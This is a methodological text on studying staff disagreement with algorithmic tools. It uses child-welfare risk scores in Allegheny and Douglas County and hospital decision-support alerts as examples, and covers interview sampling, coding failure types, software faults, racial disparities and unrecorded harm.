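Real cases differ, so it is hard to tell whether two nurses disagree about the tool or saw different patients. Researchers can remove that difference by giving every participant the same vignette, a short invented case. *Design, validation and piloting of clinical vignettes* describes 16 vignettes that critical-care specialists wrote to study decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Intensive-care specialists in Chile, Spain and the United States checked them, and the researchers piloted them in all three countries.

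Vignettes also test a score's influence better than a "what if" question does. Researchers can give every screener the same family's case, show half of them a score of 6 and the other half a score of 16, and compare their recommendations. In an office of 13, however, only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) shows how a shared case can reveal responses that fall between accepting a recommendation and overriding it. Critical-care clinicians considered a patient vignette with AI information. Some took a recommended plan as a starting point and made it less aggressive, for instance by waiting to see how the patient responded to fluids before adding a second drug to raise her blood pressure. But a vignette lacks the pressures of real work, such as a distressed caller or a manager counting overrides, so a supervisor who confidently rejects a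 score there may still follow it at work.

A mock-up, a sketch of a changed interface, gives staff something specific to react to. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) explored ten ideas for changing the AFST with 12 of its users, and illustrated seven of the ideas. They started with three and added the rest after their first visit. One of the additions came from a screener who wanted to take facts out of the score and see what changed.

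One sketch listed reasons why a case might be unusual, such as a missing perpetrator. It reminded a screener of a child with serious behavioural-health diagnoses who had received services in another county. The screener believed the tool lacked those records. The child's score was low, but the hotline had to screen the case in. An interviewer who hears a story like this should put the sketch aside and ask when the case happened.

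Mock-ups are less useful for predicting whether a new feature would work. All eight people who discussed controlling what went into the score expected it to help, but they had only a drawing to judge. People can also misread a mock-up and approve of something the researchers didn't draw. One sketch showed a curve of possible scores, and a screener thought it reflected whether past reports about the family had been founded. Her misreading showed what uncertainty meant to her, but her approval was not evidence that the curve would work.

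Staff discussing the tool together in a focus group can quickly establish whether a fault is confined to one shift, and their arguments show where office norms are unsettled. The researcher should put supervisors and screeners in separate groups and have participants write down a case before anyone speaks, so that the first story doesn't set the topic for everyone. Focus groups are a poor way to learn about private workarounds. Six people in a group also shouldn't be counted as six interviews, because each hears the others' answers.

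### How many interviews are enough

If a share *p* of staff know about a problem, the chance that a randomly chosen person doesn't know is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* interviews reach at least one person who does know is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of staff who know | 5 interviews | 13 interviews | 29 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 23% | 49% | 77% |
| 10 percent | 41% | 75% | 95% |
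| 20 percent | 67% | 95% | over 99% |

The formula holds only if researchers choose people at random from a large workforce and everyone who knows about the problem mentions it. The second condition often isn't met. If only half of those who know would tell an interviewer, 5 percent of staff would report a problem that 10 percent know about, and 13 interviews would have a 49 percent chance of uncovering it. Knowledge may also be concentrated in one group. If only the night shift knows about a fault, interviewing more of the day shift won't uncover it.

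In a small office, the formula underestimates the chance of reaching someone who knows about a problem, because each interview leaves fewer staff to choose from. If two people out of 20 know about a problem, 13 interviews have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Finding one problem is also much easier than finding them all. Suppose a tool has ten separate faults, each known to 10 percent of staff, and knowing about one doesn't make a person more or less likely to know about another. On average, seven or eight of the faults would be known to at least one of 13 interviewees, but the chance that all ten would be is only about 5 percent. With 29 interviewees, that chance rises to 62 percent.

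Qualitative researchers more often stop at saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. Flanagan counted incidents instead of people. According to Woolsey, he thought a study might need as few as 100 incidents or as many as 4,000, and could stop when another 100 added only two or three new behaviours. Woolsey planned 80 interviews for her friendship study and stopped at 70. Twenty-nine interviews with two cases each would supply only 58 incidents. But Flanagan wanted to cover everything that mattered in an activity, and a study of one tool's failures can be narrower.

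Interviews can appear to reach saturation before they have uncovered all the problems. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) stopped after 12 interviews with graphic designers because no new insights were appearing. If 10 percent of staff know about a problem, 12 interviews with randomly chosen staff have a 28 percent chance of missing it (0.9^12). Answers may also repeat because researchers keep asking similar people the same questions.

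A third approach, known as information power, bases the number of interviews on how much each one can contribute. A study needs fewer people if its aim is narrow, the participants know the subject well and the conversations are detailed. This is a good reason to draw cases from the log, since a screener with the file open can give a fuller account. The approach doesn't produce a figure, though, so researchers can't use it to say how likely they are to have missed something.

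When there are too many staff to interview everyone, as in a hospital with 500 nurses, researchers could hold 29 one-hour interviews across wards and shifts, then choose five cases for two-hour interviews, for a total of 39 hours. They could then use an anonymous questionnaire to ask the other nurses whether they have seen the same problems.

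## Sorting staff accounts into types of failure

Interviews with staff produce dozens of accounts, some precise and some little more than complaints. Before a developer can do much with them, researchers need to turn them into a list of failures and the cases in which each occurred. They should count cases, meaning one referral or one patient at the moment of decision. A screener may describe three cases in an hour or return to the same one three times, so counting people or remarks would give the wrong total.

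### A record for each case

For each case, the researcher notes what the tool showed, what the staff member knew and what staff decided. The staff member's theory about why the tool erred goes in a separate field. One of the cases that Kawakami and colleagues heard about in Allegheny would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the tool showed | A high score |
| What the screener knew | The child's father was in jail and had no contact with the child |
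| What staff decided | They overrode the score, having no other evidence of immediate danger |
| Why the screener thinks the tool erred | It counted the father |

An agency's own record should also include the exact score, the date and the version of the tool, so that someone can find the referral again. A report with too little detail may be unusable later. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, gathered 82 reports of faulty hospital alerts and had to drop nine for lack of detail.

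If a screener and her supervisor both describe a referral, it still counts as one case. Wright and colleagues combined such accounts into a fuller one and went back to the hospital when the accounts conflicted. Researchers should also keep the separate versions, because a screener and a supervisor who remember different facts may have had different information when they decided.

### Right about the score, wrong about the cause

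A worker's theory about why a tool failed gets its own field because it can be partly right. The Douglas County caseworker blamed a low score on a drink-driving charge, which the model didn't use. But the caseworker was right that the tool couldn't "catch" the family's newer trouble. According to the report, a divorce may have set off a parent's drinking and drug use.

Caseworkers seem to have assumed, understandably, that the tool used all the records they had just read when reviewing a family's past. According to Wildeman and his co-authors, caseworkers reviewed child-welfare records and parents' court records, while the model used child-welfare and benefits data.

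A coder should classify this case by what the caseworker knew, and so group it with cases where the tool lacked a relevant fact. The caseworker's theory is still worth recording, because if ten caseworkers hold the same mistaken belief, the training probably needs to change.

A staff member's explanation for a score may be wrong for one tool but right for another. An Allegheny screener attributed a family's high score to the father's criminal record and the mother's drug use, although nobody had reported the family before. The AFST uses some criminal-justice and behavioural-health records, so an analyst would have to check the family's data before rejecting this explanation.

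### From 1,529 codes to four themes

Researchers usually start looking for cases in a long transcript by coding it, which means attaching a short label to each relevant passage. In open coding, they write the labels as they read instead of choosing from a list, so they can record failures that nobody expected. For example, they might label a remark about an uncle who had moved out "former household member still on referral".

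Kawakami and colleagues had about nine and a half hours of transcribed recordings and 92 pages of notes. They coded some material together to settle how detailed the codes should be. Two or three researchers then coded each participant's material, and at least one of them had observed or interviewed that person. After resolving their disagreements, they had 1,529 different codes.

They grouped these by affinity diagramming. In this method, researchers put each code on a separate note, move notes that seem to belong together into clusters, name the clusters, and then cluster those. The 1,529 codes became 380 themes, then 71, then 14 and finally four:

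- what staff knew about a case that the model didn't
- what they believed about the tool
- pressure from the organisation
- the mismatch between what the tool predicts and what staff have to decide

These themes answer the study's question of how staff decide when to rely on the tool, but they are too broad to serve as a list of failures. For example, the theme about beliefs covers both the screeners' guessing games and the score that fell from 14 to 7, and only the score change gives a developer something to investigate. The 1,529 codes also don't measure the number of problems, since one talkative screener can supply dozens of codes.

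Researchers who want a list of failures can use open coding to find the cases, then group the case records instead of the codes. They should stop grouping while each group is still narrow enough for them to identify something specific to check.

### Seven types of failure

The cases from Allegheny and Douglas County fit seven types. The middle column gives the rule for assigning a case.

| Failure type | Use it when | Real case |
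|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or record | The tool counted someone or something that should not affect this case | Allegheny: a father in jail, with no contact with his child, counted towards a high score |
| Relevant fact absent | Staff knew something important that the tool's data lacked | Allegheny: a family scored low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, so staff screened the report in |
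| Wrong target or time span | The tool predicts something other than what staff have to decide | Allegheny: a screener said the risk of removal within two years sometimes had little to do with immediate safety |
| Unstable output | The output changes although staff can see no change in the inputs | Allegheny: a supervisor ran the score twice and got 14, then 7 |
| Output no one can act on | Staff can't tell which decision the output supports | Douglas County: a team unsure about a complex referral opened the score, found an 8 and was no wiser |
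| Output missing or late | Staff have to decide before they have an output | Douglas County: some referrals that arrived after 5 pm never received a score |
| Recommendation treated as an order | Staff follow the output because they think they must | Allegheny: a screener switched to screen-in, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level |

In several of these cases the tool did what its designers intended, so they are not malfunctions. The AFST's designers deliberately chose the two-year outcome. Douglas County's software ran on schedule, calculating scores once a day at the close of business. It didn't go back to referrals that came in later, so the teams had to decide without a score. The fall from 14 to 7 could have come from a software fault, or from a linked record that changed between the two runs without the supervisor knowing. After investigating,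 the developer should therefore record in a separate entry whether a case is a malfunction.

The case of the jailed father is also less clear than it looks. Kawakami and colleagues call his inclusion erroneous, but the AFST doesn't distinguish between a parent who sees a child daily and one who never does. If the county's rules require screeners to list every parent, the screener and the software both followed them, and the fault lies in the design. If the rules exclude a parent with no contact, someone made a data-entry error. A coder can assign the type of failure without knowing which rule applies, but the remedy depends on the rule.

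Staff can object to more than the time span of the tool's target. One Allegheny screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal, because nobody else can remove a child. The same screener had understood that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but instead saw it flag families the agency investigated every time someone reported them.

A fact can be missing from an algorithm's data even though staff recorded it elsewhere. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared caseworkers' written notes with the ratings they gave the same families on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more complex algorithms have since drawn on. In 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the caseworker rated that item "no risk." This doesn't show which record was right, since a caseworker may have completed the two at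 different times or judged that a danger had passed. But any algorithm that used only the ratings would have missed what was in the notes.

The seven types cover some of the failures that hospital staff describe, but not all. In the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinical leads said that staff often enter abnormal vital signs after the event, which makes it hard to design an alert that responds in time. This failure fits "missing or late". The same study found that alerts can go to the wrong people when the record of a patient's care team is incomplete, which fits none of the types. Coders should put such cases in an "other" category, review it regularly and create a new type once it contains several similar cases.

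### When two coders disagree

One Douglas County team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had scored 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated, since she had heard nothing to suggest the child was malnourished, he had small pieces of soap to wash with, and he had eventually made it home from school that day.

A coder could reasonably say that the tool lacked relevant facts, because it had no information about the food or the soap. Another could choose "wrong target or time span", because every point concerned how the child was doing then, not whether a judge would remove him within two years. To choose between them, a coder can ask whether the caseworker would have accepted the score if the tool had known about the soap. If she would still have objected to a two-year prediction, the problem is the target. The transcript doesn't include enough information to tell, so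 it is best to record both types and mark the case as unclear.

Two people should sort every case separately before they compare answers. Ideally, only one of them conducted the interview. The interviewer remembers the context, but may also remember her own interpretation as if the participant had said it.

The share of cases on which coders agree can be flattering, because they will sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa. If *A* is the share of cases on which they agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

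*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 cases belongs under "relevant fact absent". Each says yes to 24, and they agree on 32, so the observed agreement, *A*, is 0.80. By chance, both would say yes to 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and no to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so the chance agreement, *C*, is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

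The eight cases the coders disagreed on are more useful than the 0.58 because they show which definitions are vague. After rewriting a definition, the coders should sort all 40 cases again, including those they had agreed on. Wildeman and his co-authors did something similar without a list of types to start from. They analyzed the Douglas County transcripts qualitatively twice, independently, and used written memos to resolve the differences.

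High agreement shows only that two people apply the definitions the same way, and both could still be wrong about what happened to the family.

### How 68 hospital alerts went wrong

Wright and colleagues knew the cause of each failure, which researchers working from staff accounts usually do not. They collected cases through 92 interviews at five American healthcare organisations, a survey, alert logs and the comments that users typed when overriding alerts. They counted as a malfunction any case in which decision support did not work "as designed or expected". After exclusions, they had 68 malfunctions from 14 sites.

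The researchers began with a simple list of categories and added to it after each site visit. They then sorted the cases by hand in three rounds, much as in affinity diagramming, and ended with four labels for each case: its cause, how someone discovered it, when it began and how it affected the alert. In one case, an analyst mistyped the minimum age in a rule that recommends chlamydia screening for young women, so the rule fired for girls who were too young. They labeled this case "build error", "reported by an end user", "from its implementation" and "fires when it should not".

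| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | A rule meant for an inhaled drug also fired for the nasal spray |
| The design was wrong | 11 | An expert meant to cover all heparins, a group of blood thinners, but left some out |
| New code or term, but nobody updated the rule | 10 | The drug list gained a new form of an epilepsy drug, and the monitoring alert ignored it |
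| Defect in the health-record software | 10 | Importing rules scrambled some diagnosis codes |
| Moving rules between computer systems | 7 | Staff accidentally moved an unfinished rule into live use |
| Changed or unexpected values | 6 | The system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug-classification service returned "false" for every query |
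| Text that did not match the rule | 3 | An alert cited a diagnosis on the patient's problem list, but also fired when it wasn't there |
| Someone wrongly switched a rule on or off | 2 | Nobody enabled a flu-vaccine reminder because the person responsible was on leave |
| Someone changed a component that other rules shared | 1 | An edit to a list of heart-disease codes fixed one rule and broke another |

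A nurse could hardly have identified most of these causes. If she sees an alert for the wrong patient, she can't know whether an analyst mistyped an age or a software upgrade went wrong. The same kind of cause can also produce opposite effects. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved how a patient takes a drug, including both false alerts and alerts that failed to appear. Staff accounts should therefore be sorted by what staff saw and knew, and the developer can add the cause.

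Staff can sometimes say when a malfunction began, which can help identify its cause. Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 were present from the day the rule went live, and 31 began later, often because of a change elsewhere. A staff member's comment that "it was fine until about March" could lead a developer straight to that month's software upgrade.

Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, more than half. Staff or researchers found 17 by reviewing how often alerts fired, five by reading override comments and five by testing. Four more came to light in other ways: two through a review of the data that rules relied on, one during a demonstration and one during an investigation of another fault.

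The interviews and the survey could collect only malfunctions that somebody already knew about, and only a few sites supplied logs or comments that could reveal others, so these figures don't mean that users catch half of all malfunctions. Wright and colleagues worried that users reported such a large share, because they thought good testing and monitoring should catch most malfunctions before they reach a user.

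Users were also much more likely to notice a false alert than a missing one. In the collection, 33 malfunctions made alerts fire when they shouldn't have, 18 stopped alerts that should have fired, 14 showed the wrong text or action, and three slowed the system down. The true share of missing alerts may well be higher. At one hospital, responses from an outside service that checked whether orders for scans were appropriate didn't get through for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, but nobody complained, and an automated monitor caught the failure. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, had already concluded that alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect.

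A list of failures built from interviews will have the same gap. If "output missing or late" contains two cases and "wrong person or record" contains 20, the difference may reflect which failures staff can see.

The hospital causes apply only partly to risk scores. An outdated code or a failed connection can affect either kind of tool. But an alert meant for women aged 16 to 25 plainly should not fire for a ten-year-old, while no comparable rule determines what one family's score should be. The hospital list also omits tools that work as intended but predict the wrong thing. Definitions of a malfunction vary too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* counts any undesired output of an alert in a given workflow, including output caused by a poor interface. A hospital that adopted this wider definition could report more malfunctions even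 if its alerts had not changed.

### From "Dad was added" to a testable statement

An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a report on a mother with no history with the agency. Then "Dad was added to the report", and the tool recommended an automatic screen-in. The screener attributed this to the father having children with other people who had a long history with the agency.

The record should separate the event from the screener's explanation of it. The high-risk label appeared after the father was added to the referral. The screener's theory is that his other children's history caused it. The published account omits the score before he was added, the final decision, and where he lived.

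Other accounts suggest that where he lived could matter. A colleague worried about the effect of people who don't live in the house, such as a father who hasn't seen his 15-year-old since the boy was three. In Douglas County, a team thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight and left out the new step-parent the child was temporarily living with. Together with the jailed father's case, these suggest a first version of the statement: "Scores rise when a non-resident parent is added."

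A developer could test that, but it is almost bound to be true, because adding any parent to a referral, even one with no history, tends to raise the AFST's estimate. The screeners' complaint was about the history that comes with the person. A better version says:

> When a referral includes a parent who lives elsewhere, that parent's history raises the score, even if nothing else on the referral changes.

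To check it, the developer takes a sample of past referrals that include a non-resident parent and runs three versions of each on a test copy of the software. The scores below are invented.

| Version of the referral | Score |
|---|---|
| Father left out | 9 |
| Father included, with a blank history | 11 |
| Father included, with his real history | 18 |

In this example, the extra parent adds two points and his history adds seven, which is enough to trigger the high-risk protocol. The developer should also compare the estimated probabilities, because a small change in probability may not change a family's score. Each version should be run twice, because if the same referral can score 14 and then 7, a seven-point difference between versions can't be attributed to the father.

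Before the test, the developer and the researchers should agree on what result would count against the statement, such as the father's history changing the score by less than one point in most of the sample. If they get that result, the screener may still have seen the label appear, and the next step is to find out what else changed on the referral that day. If the scores rise, the screener was right about how the tool behaves, but the scores aren't necessarily too high, because a father who lives elsewhere can still put a child at risk.

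## Checking disagreements against case records

Running a referral with and without the father shows how much his history changes the score. To find out whether the higher score was too high, someone has to check the case records. The records may show that the tool failed, that the staff member made an error, or that the score was a sound prediction but the staff member was deciding a different question.

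### The uncle who may have moved out

The invented referral about the boy left outside after dark scored 17, when the screener expected 8 or 9. The analyst first recalculates the score from the inputs saved that day. A different result would point to a software fault. If the score is still 17, the analyst runs the referral again without the uncle. If it then falls to 9, including the uncle explains why the score was higher than the screener expected.

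The analyst then needs to know where the uncle was living. If an investigator's notes confirm that he left in January, the tool counted someone it shouldn't have, and the screener caught the failure. If he was still living there, the caller and the screener were both mistaken, though the screener had good reason to believe the caller. The notes might also show that he moved out but looks after the boy every day, in which case people could reasonably disagree about whether the tool should count him.

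*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which a judge had told the agency to look into a family whose child was already in custody. The screener predicted a high score, got a 20, and still wanted to screen the referral out because an investigation would be no use. The researchers say the tool over-scored this family, but the disagreement looks like a difference of aims. The screener's objection would hold at any score, and the 20 may have been a fair prediction given the family's long history.

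Two experienced colleagues who had no part in the decision can help tell these explanations apart. They read the file as it stood at the time, without the score, the decision or the outcome, then judge how likely a removal is within two years and whether the agency should investigate. If they think removal is likely but, like the screener, would have screened the family out, the disagreement probably arose because the tool was predicting removal while the screener was deciding whether to investigate.

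Reviewers can't tell from one case whether the prediction was right, because most families with high scores don't have a child removed within two years. The analyst needs a group of similar cases, including those that drew no complaint. Suppose 200 investigated referrals listed a relative who had already moved out, and the model gave them an average removal risk of 25 percent, which predicts 50 removals. If only 20 happened, the model overestimates the risk for such families. If 48 happened, the scores were about right, and staff who think they are too high are probably wrong about the risk.

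### The software fault that filled in zeros

Allegheny's early software fault let researchers check disagreements on a much larger scale, because they could work out what each score should have been. When a screener ran the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores that staff had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. They left out referrals in which staff had no choice, such as those the law required them to investigate.

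Some mismatches came from later changes to case records rather than from the fault. The person listed as the alleged perpetrator on the day of the call may have a different role by the time someone recalculates the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the false zeros. An agency can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the inputs with every score.

Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. Staff overrode wrong mandatory labels more often than correct ones. They were also more likely to screen in a referral when its score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever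 the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Investigators never see the score, and their decisions suggest that staff were right to disregard the low scores. Among screened-in families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the rest. This check covers only families that staff chose to investigate.

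The study is good evidence that reading the file protected some families from the fault, but weaker evidence that staff can spot a bad score. Screeners could read the family's correct history in the county's database, so they would have produced much the same pattern even if they had paid little attention to the score. The screen-in rate stayed steady among families that should have carried the mandatory label, which fits that explanation.

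"Wrong" here means only that a score differed from the one the model would have produced with correct inputs. Even with correct inputs, the score could have been a poor guide to the child's risk.

### How the fault came to light

De-Arteaga and colleagues write only that the fault "was discovered" some time after the county introduced the tool. They don't say who found it or mention a report from staff. They also suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, which implies that staff didn't detect it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say that call screeners were not aware of the fault.

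So there is no evidence that anyone on the hotline reported the fault, though staff may have complained about its effects. In the county's surveys, most screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and the false zeros could have caused some of those scores. If someone had collected these complaints and sorted them by what the screener knew, they might have noticed a run of low scores for families with long histories.

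Sources disagree about how long the fault lasted. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, 30 months after the tool's introduction. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct after December 2017, which would mean the fault lasted about 17 months. On either account, staff worked with the fault for more than a year. Good overrides corrected decisions about individual families but did not fix the queries.

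The county let researchers study the fault and publish their findings. De-Arteaga and colleagues say such faults are common but few organisations disclose them.

### Newer and more experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, because the screeners they studied had learned to decide without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with records on 76 screeners. Eleven were senior staff who each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards. Sixteen were junior staff who started later and handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary workers.

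At every displayed score, senior screeners' referrals were more likely to end in an investigation than junior screeners' referrals. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. With other recorded features of the referral held constant, one extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones.

But the groups did about equally well when the score was too low. Among referrals without a mandatory label, senior screeners' screen-in rate was 14 points higher for underestimated referrals than for correctly scored ones that displayed the same number. The difference was 15 points for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones, and the variation between groups could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that only people trained before the tool was introduced can work around its errors.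 It doesn't show that newer screeners would manage alone, because supervisors make the final decision and may have corrected some of their recommendations.

Staff of all kinds were much worse at compensating for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Across all referrals, an underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while an overestimated one lowered it by less than four. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, or may find overestimates harder to recognise. Their comparison also doesn't account for the size of each error, so the difference may arise because the overestimates were smaller. An agency that relies on staff to catch errors should still expect less protection for families whose scores are too high.

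### Racial disparities with and without the tool

Disagreements can change how an agency treats whole groups of families, even when nobody can tell which individual decisions were right. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the AFST had made every decision. They assumed it would screen in all referrals scoring 15 or more, the scores its first version displayed as high-risk, and screen out the rest. The table compares that policy with what staff did.

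| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff cut the gap between Black and white children to 9 points, from the 20 points the tool alone would have produced. They screened in about 2,400 fewer Black children and about 400 more white children than the tool would have, counting a child once for each report. The size of the reduction depends on the threshold, and the one used here, 15, gave the second-largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20. But staff decisions had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every threshold the researchers used.

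In interviews, many staff said that the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services and too low if they had little record. Black families tend to have longer records, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap. Some screeners also consciously allowed for bias in who gets reported. But staff weren't trying to balance numbers, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome."

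In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared almost 80,000 general protective services referrals from before and after staff started using the tool to see whether the racial gap in screening decisions changed. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving white children. The researchers estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points, and by 6 percentage points among referrals with scores of 18 to 20.

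The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with the tool operating without oversight, which is the difference between 9 and 20 in the table. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, which corresponds to the smaller drop from 11.3 to 9. Their estimate is larger than that drop because they used more years of data and counted referrals instead of children.

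The mandatory label probably explains how the tool helped staff narrow their racial gap even though its own gap was wider. Before they had the tool, staff screened in high-scoring Black families more often than white families with similar scores. Once the software defaulted both to an investigation, the two groups' screen-in rates moved closer together. Staff still departed from the score often enough to keep most of the tool's wider gap out of the final decisions.

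Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with an unsupervised tool "purely theoretical", since nobody designed the AFST to work that way. This is fair, but the comparison is still useful to an agency considering automating decisions or discouraging overrides. Their estimate assumes that nothing else narrowed the gap at the same time. The overall gap also widened again in later years, though the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the AFST and still work with the county.

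Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an earlier, county-commissioned evaluation and acknowledges that the evaluation's methods were less robust than a randomised trial. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, that evaluation found smaller racial disparities in screen-in rates but possibly larger ones in accuracy.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because some groups may have more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing families with the same potential for future maltreatment, judged by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. On that measure, the gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. Foster care is an imperfect measure of maltreatment, but the result suggests much of the original gap did not reflect differences in risk.

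Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also found that 46.5 percent of staff decisions were correct, compared with 51 percent for the tool alone. A screen-in counted as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or a judge ordered the child's removal within two years, and a screen-out if neither happened. But staff were asking whether there was food in the fridge or whether a parent was on drugs. If a screener sent an investigator to a hungry child and the visit solved the problem, the decision would be counted as wrong. At least some of the 4.5-point difference may therefore exist because staff were not trying to predict later reports or removals.

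The same data can make disagreement look more definite than it was. In a 2022 story carried by the Pulitzer Center, the Associated Press said that social workers disagreed with the scores about one-third of the time. That is roughly the share of decisions that differed from the researchers' hypothetical policy. By that measure, a supervisor who accepted a score of 16 but saw no need for a visit would count as disagreeing, although the county had no rule requiring a visit at that score.

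### When the override is the mistake

Overrides can also widen disparities. Cheng and Chouldechova describe research by Albright on Kentucky, where a risk tool advised judges on bail. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was release without payment, and judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues add that the racial gap in judges' decisions with the tool was wider than in their earlier decisions or in the tool's recommendations. Overrides had the opposite effect in Allegheny, so an agency has to measure what its own staff's overrides do.

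Drug alerts give more direct evidence, because a reviewer can check the prescription against the patient's chart. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts and judged 158 (32 percent) inappropriate. They had sampled the doctors who overrode such alerts most often, so the percentage may not apply to other doctors. The finding does show that a trained professional's override does not prove an alert was wrong.

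Allegheny's staff seem to have made similar mistakes before the AFST. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that staff screened out but in which a child entered foster care within six months. After the county introduced the tool, these fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. The improvement came among high-scoring referrals, which suggests that the mandatory label helped staff catch some serious cases they would have missed.

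Screeners had little chance to learn from such mistakes. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners didn't find out what happened to families after making a recommendation, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. An agency could send each screener the outcomes of a random sample of their past cases. The sample should include cases where the screener followed the score as well as cases where they overrode it, and screeners should know that a bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was bad.

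### Harm that nobody records

Checking overrides against outcomes is hard because agencies record outcomes mainly for cases that someone acted on. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome they use to judge or train a model.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 families a high score. Staff follow the score for 750 families and investigate them. The agency later records harm to a child in 90 of those families, or 12 percent. Staff override the score for the other 250 families and screen them out. The agency later records harm in five of those, or 2 percent.

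Nobody visited the families that staff screened out, so the records may miss some of the harm in them. This could partly explain why these families appear to be six times safer, which makes the overrides look sound. If the agency learns about every harm in the families it investigates but only one in four in the others, the five recorded harms represent 20 real ones, and the true rate is 8 percent.

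If *k* is the number of harms recorded among *n* overridden cases, and *d* is the share of harms that reach the record, the true rate is

*h* = *k* / (*nd*)

| Share of harm recorded in uninvestigated families | Families with harm, out of 250 | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | 2% |
| One in four | 20 | 8% |
| One in six | 30 | 12% |
| One in ten | 50 | 20% |

At one in six, the overridden families were in as much danger as the others, and staff would have done just as well picking 250 high-scoring families at random. At one in ten, staff were screening out the families in the most danger. The agency's records are the same in all four rows.

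Even if the agency knew the true rate was 8 percent, it couldn't conclude the overrides were right. Staff would have picked out families at lower risk, but a child would have been harmed in 20 families that weren't visited. The agency would still need to know how many of those harms a visit could have prevented, and how much of a burden 250 investigations would have placed on the families and its staff.

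The problem is worse when the recorded outcome is removal. Only the agency can start a removal, so screening a family out makes one less likely whatever is happening at home. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort their accuracy figures. The count of screened-out children who later entered foster care has the same weakness, because it leaves out children in danger whom nobody reports again.

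An agency can reduce the uncertainty by using records that don't depend on its own decisions. Hospital records are one example, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone is investigating the family, but they will miss most neglect. The agency could also visit a random sample of the families it screened out. Allegheny's hotline already uses "field screens", in which a worker makes a preliminary check before the office decides whether to investigate. Such visits intrude on families staff decided to leave alone, so the sample should be small and the agency should take legal and ethical advice first.

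Another approach compares strict and lenient supervisors. If calls reach supervisors at random, a strict one will investigate families much like those a lenient one screens out, and the outcomes of those investigations show what the lenient one is missing. This doesn't work if an office steers difficult cases to particular people. Allegheny's supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that referrals did not appear to reach screeners at random, so they could estimate only a range for the racial gap among families with equal risk.

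### Failures that staff are badly placed to notice

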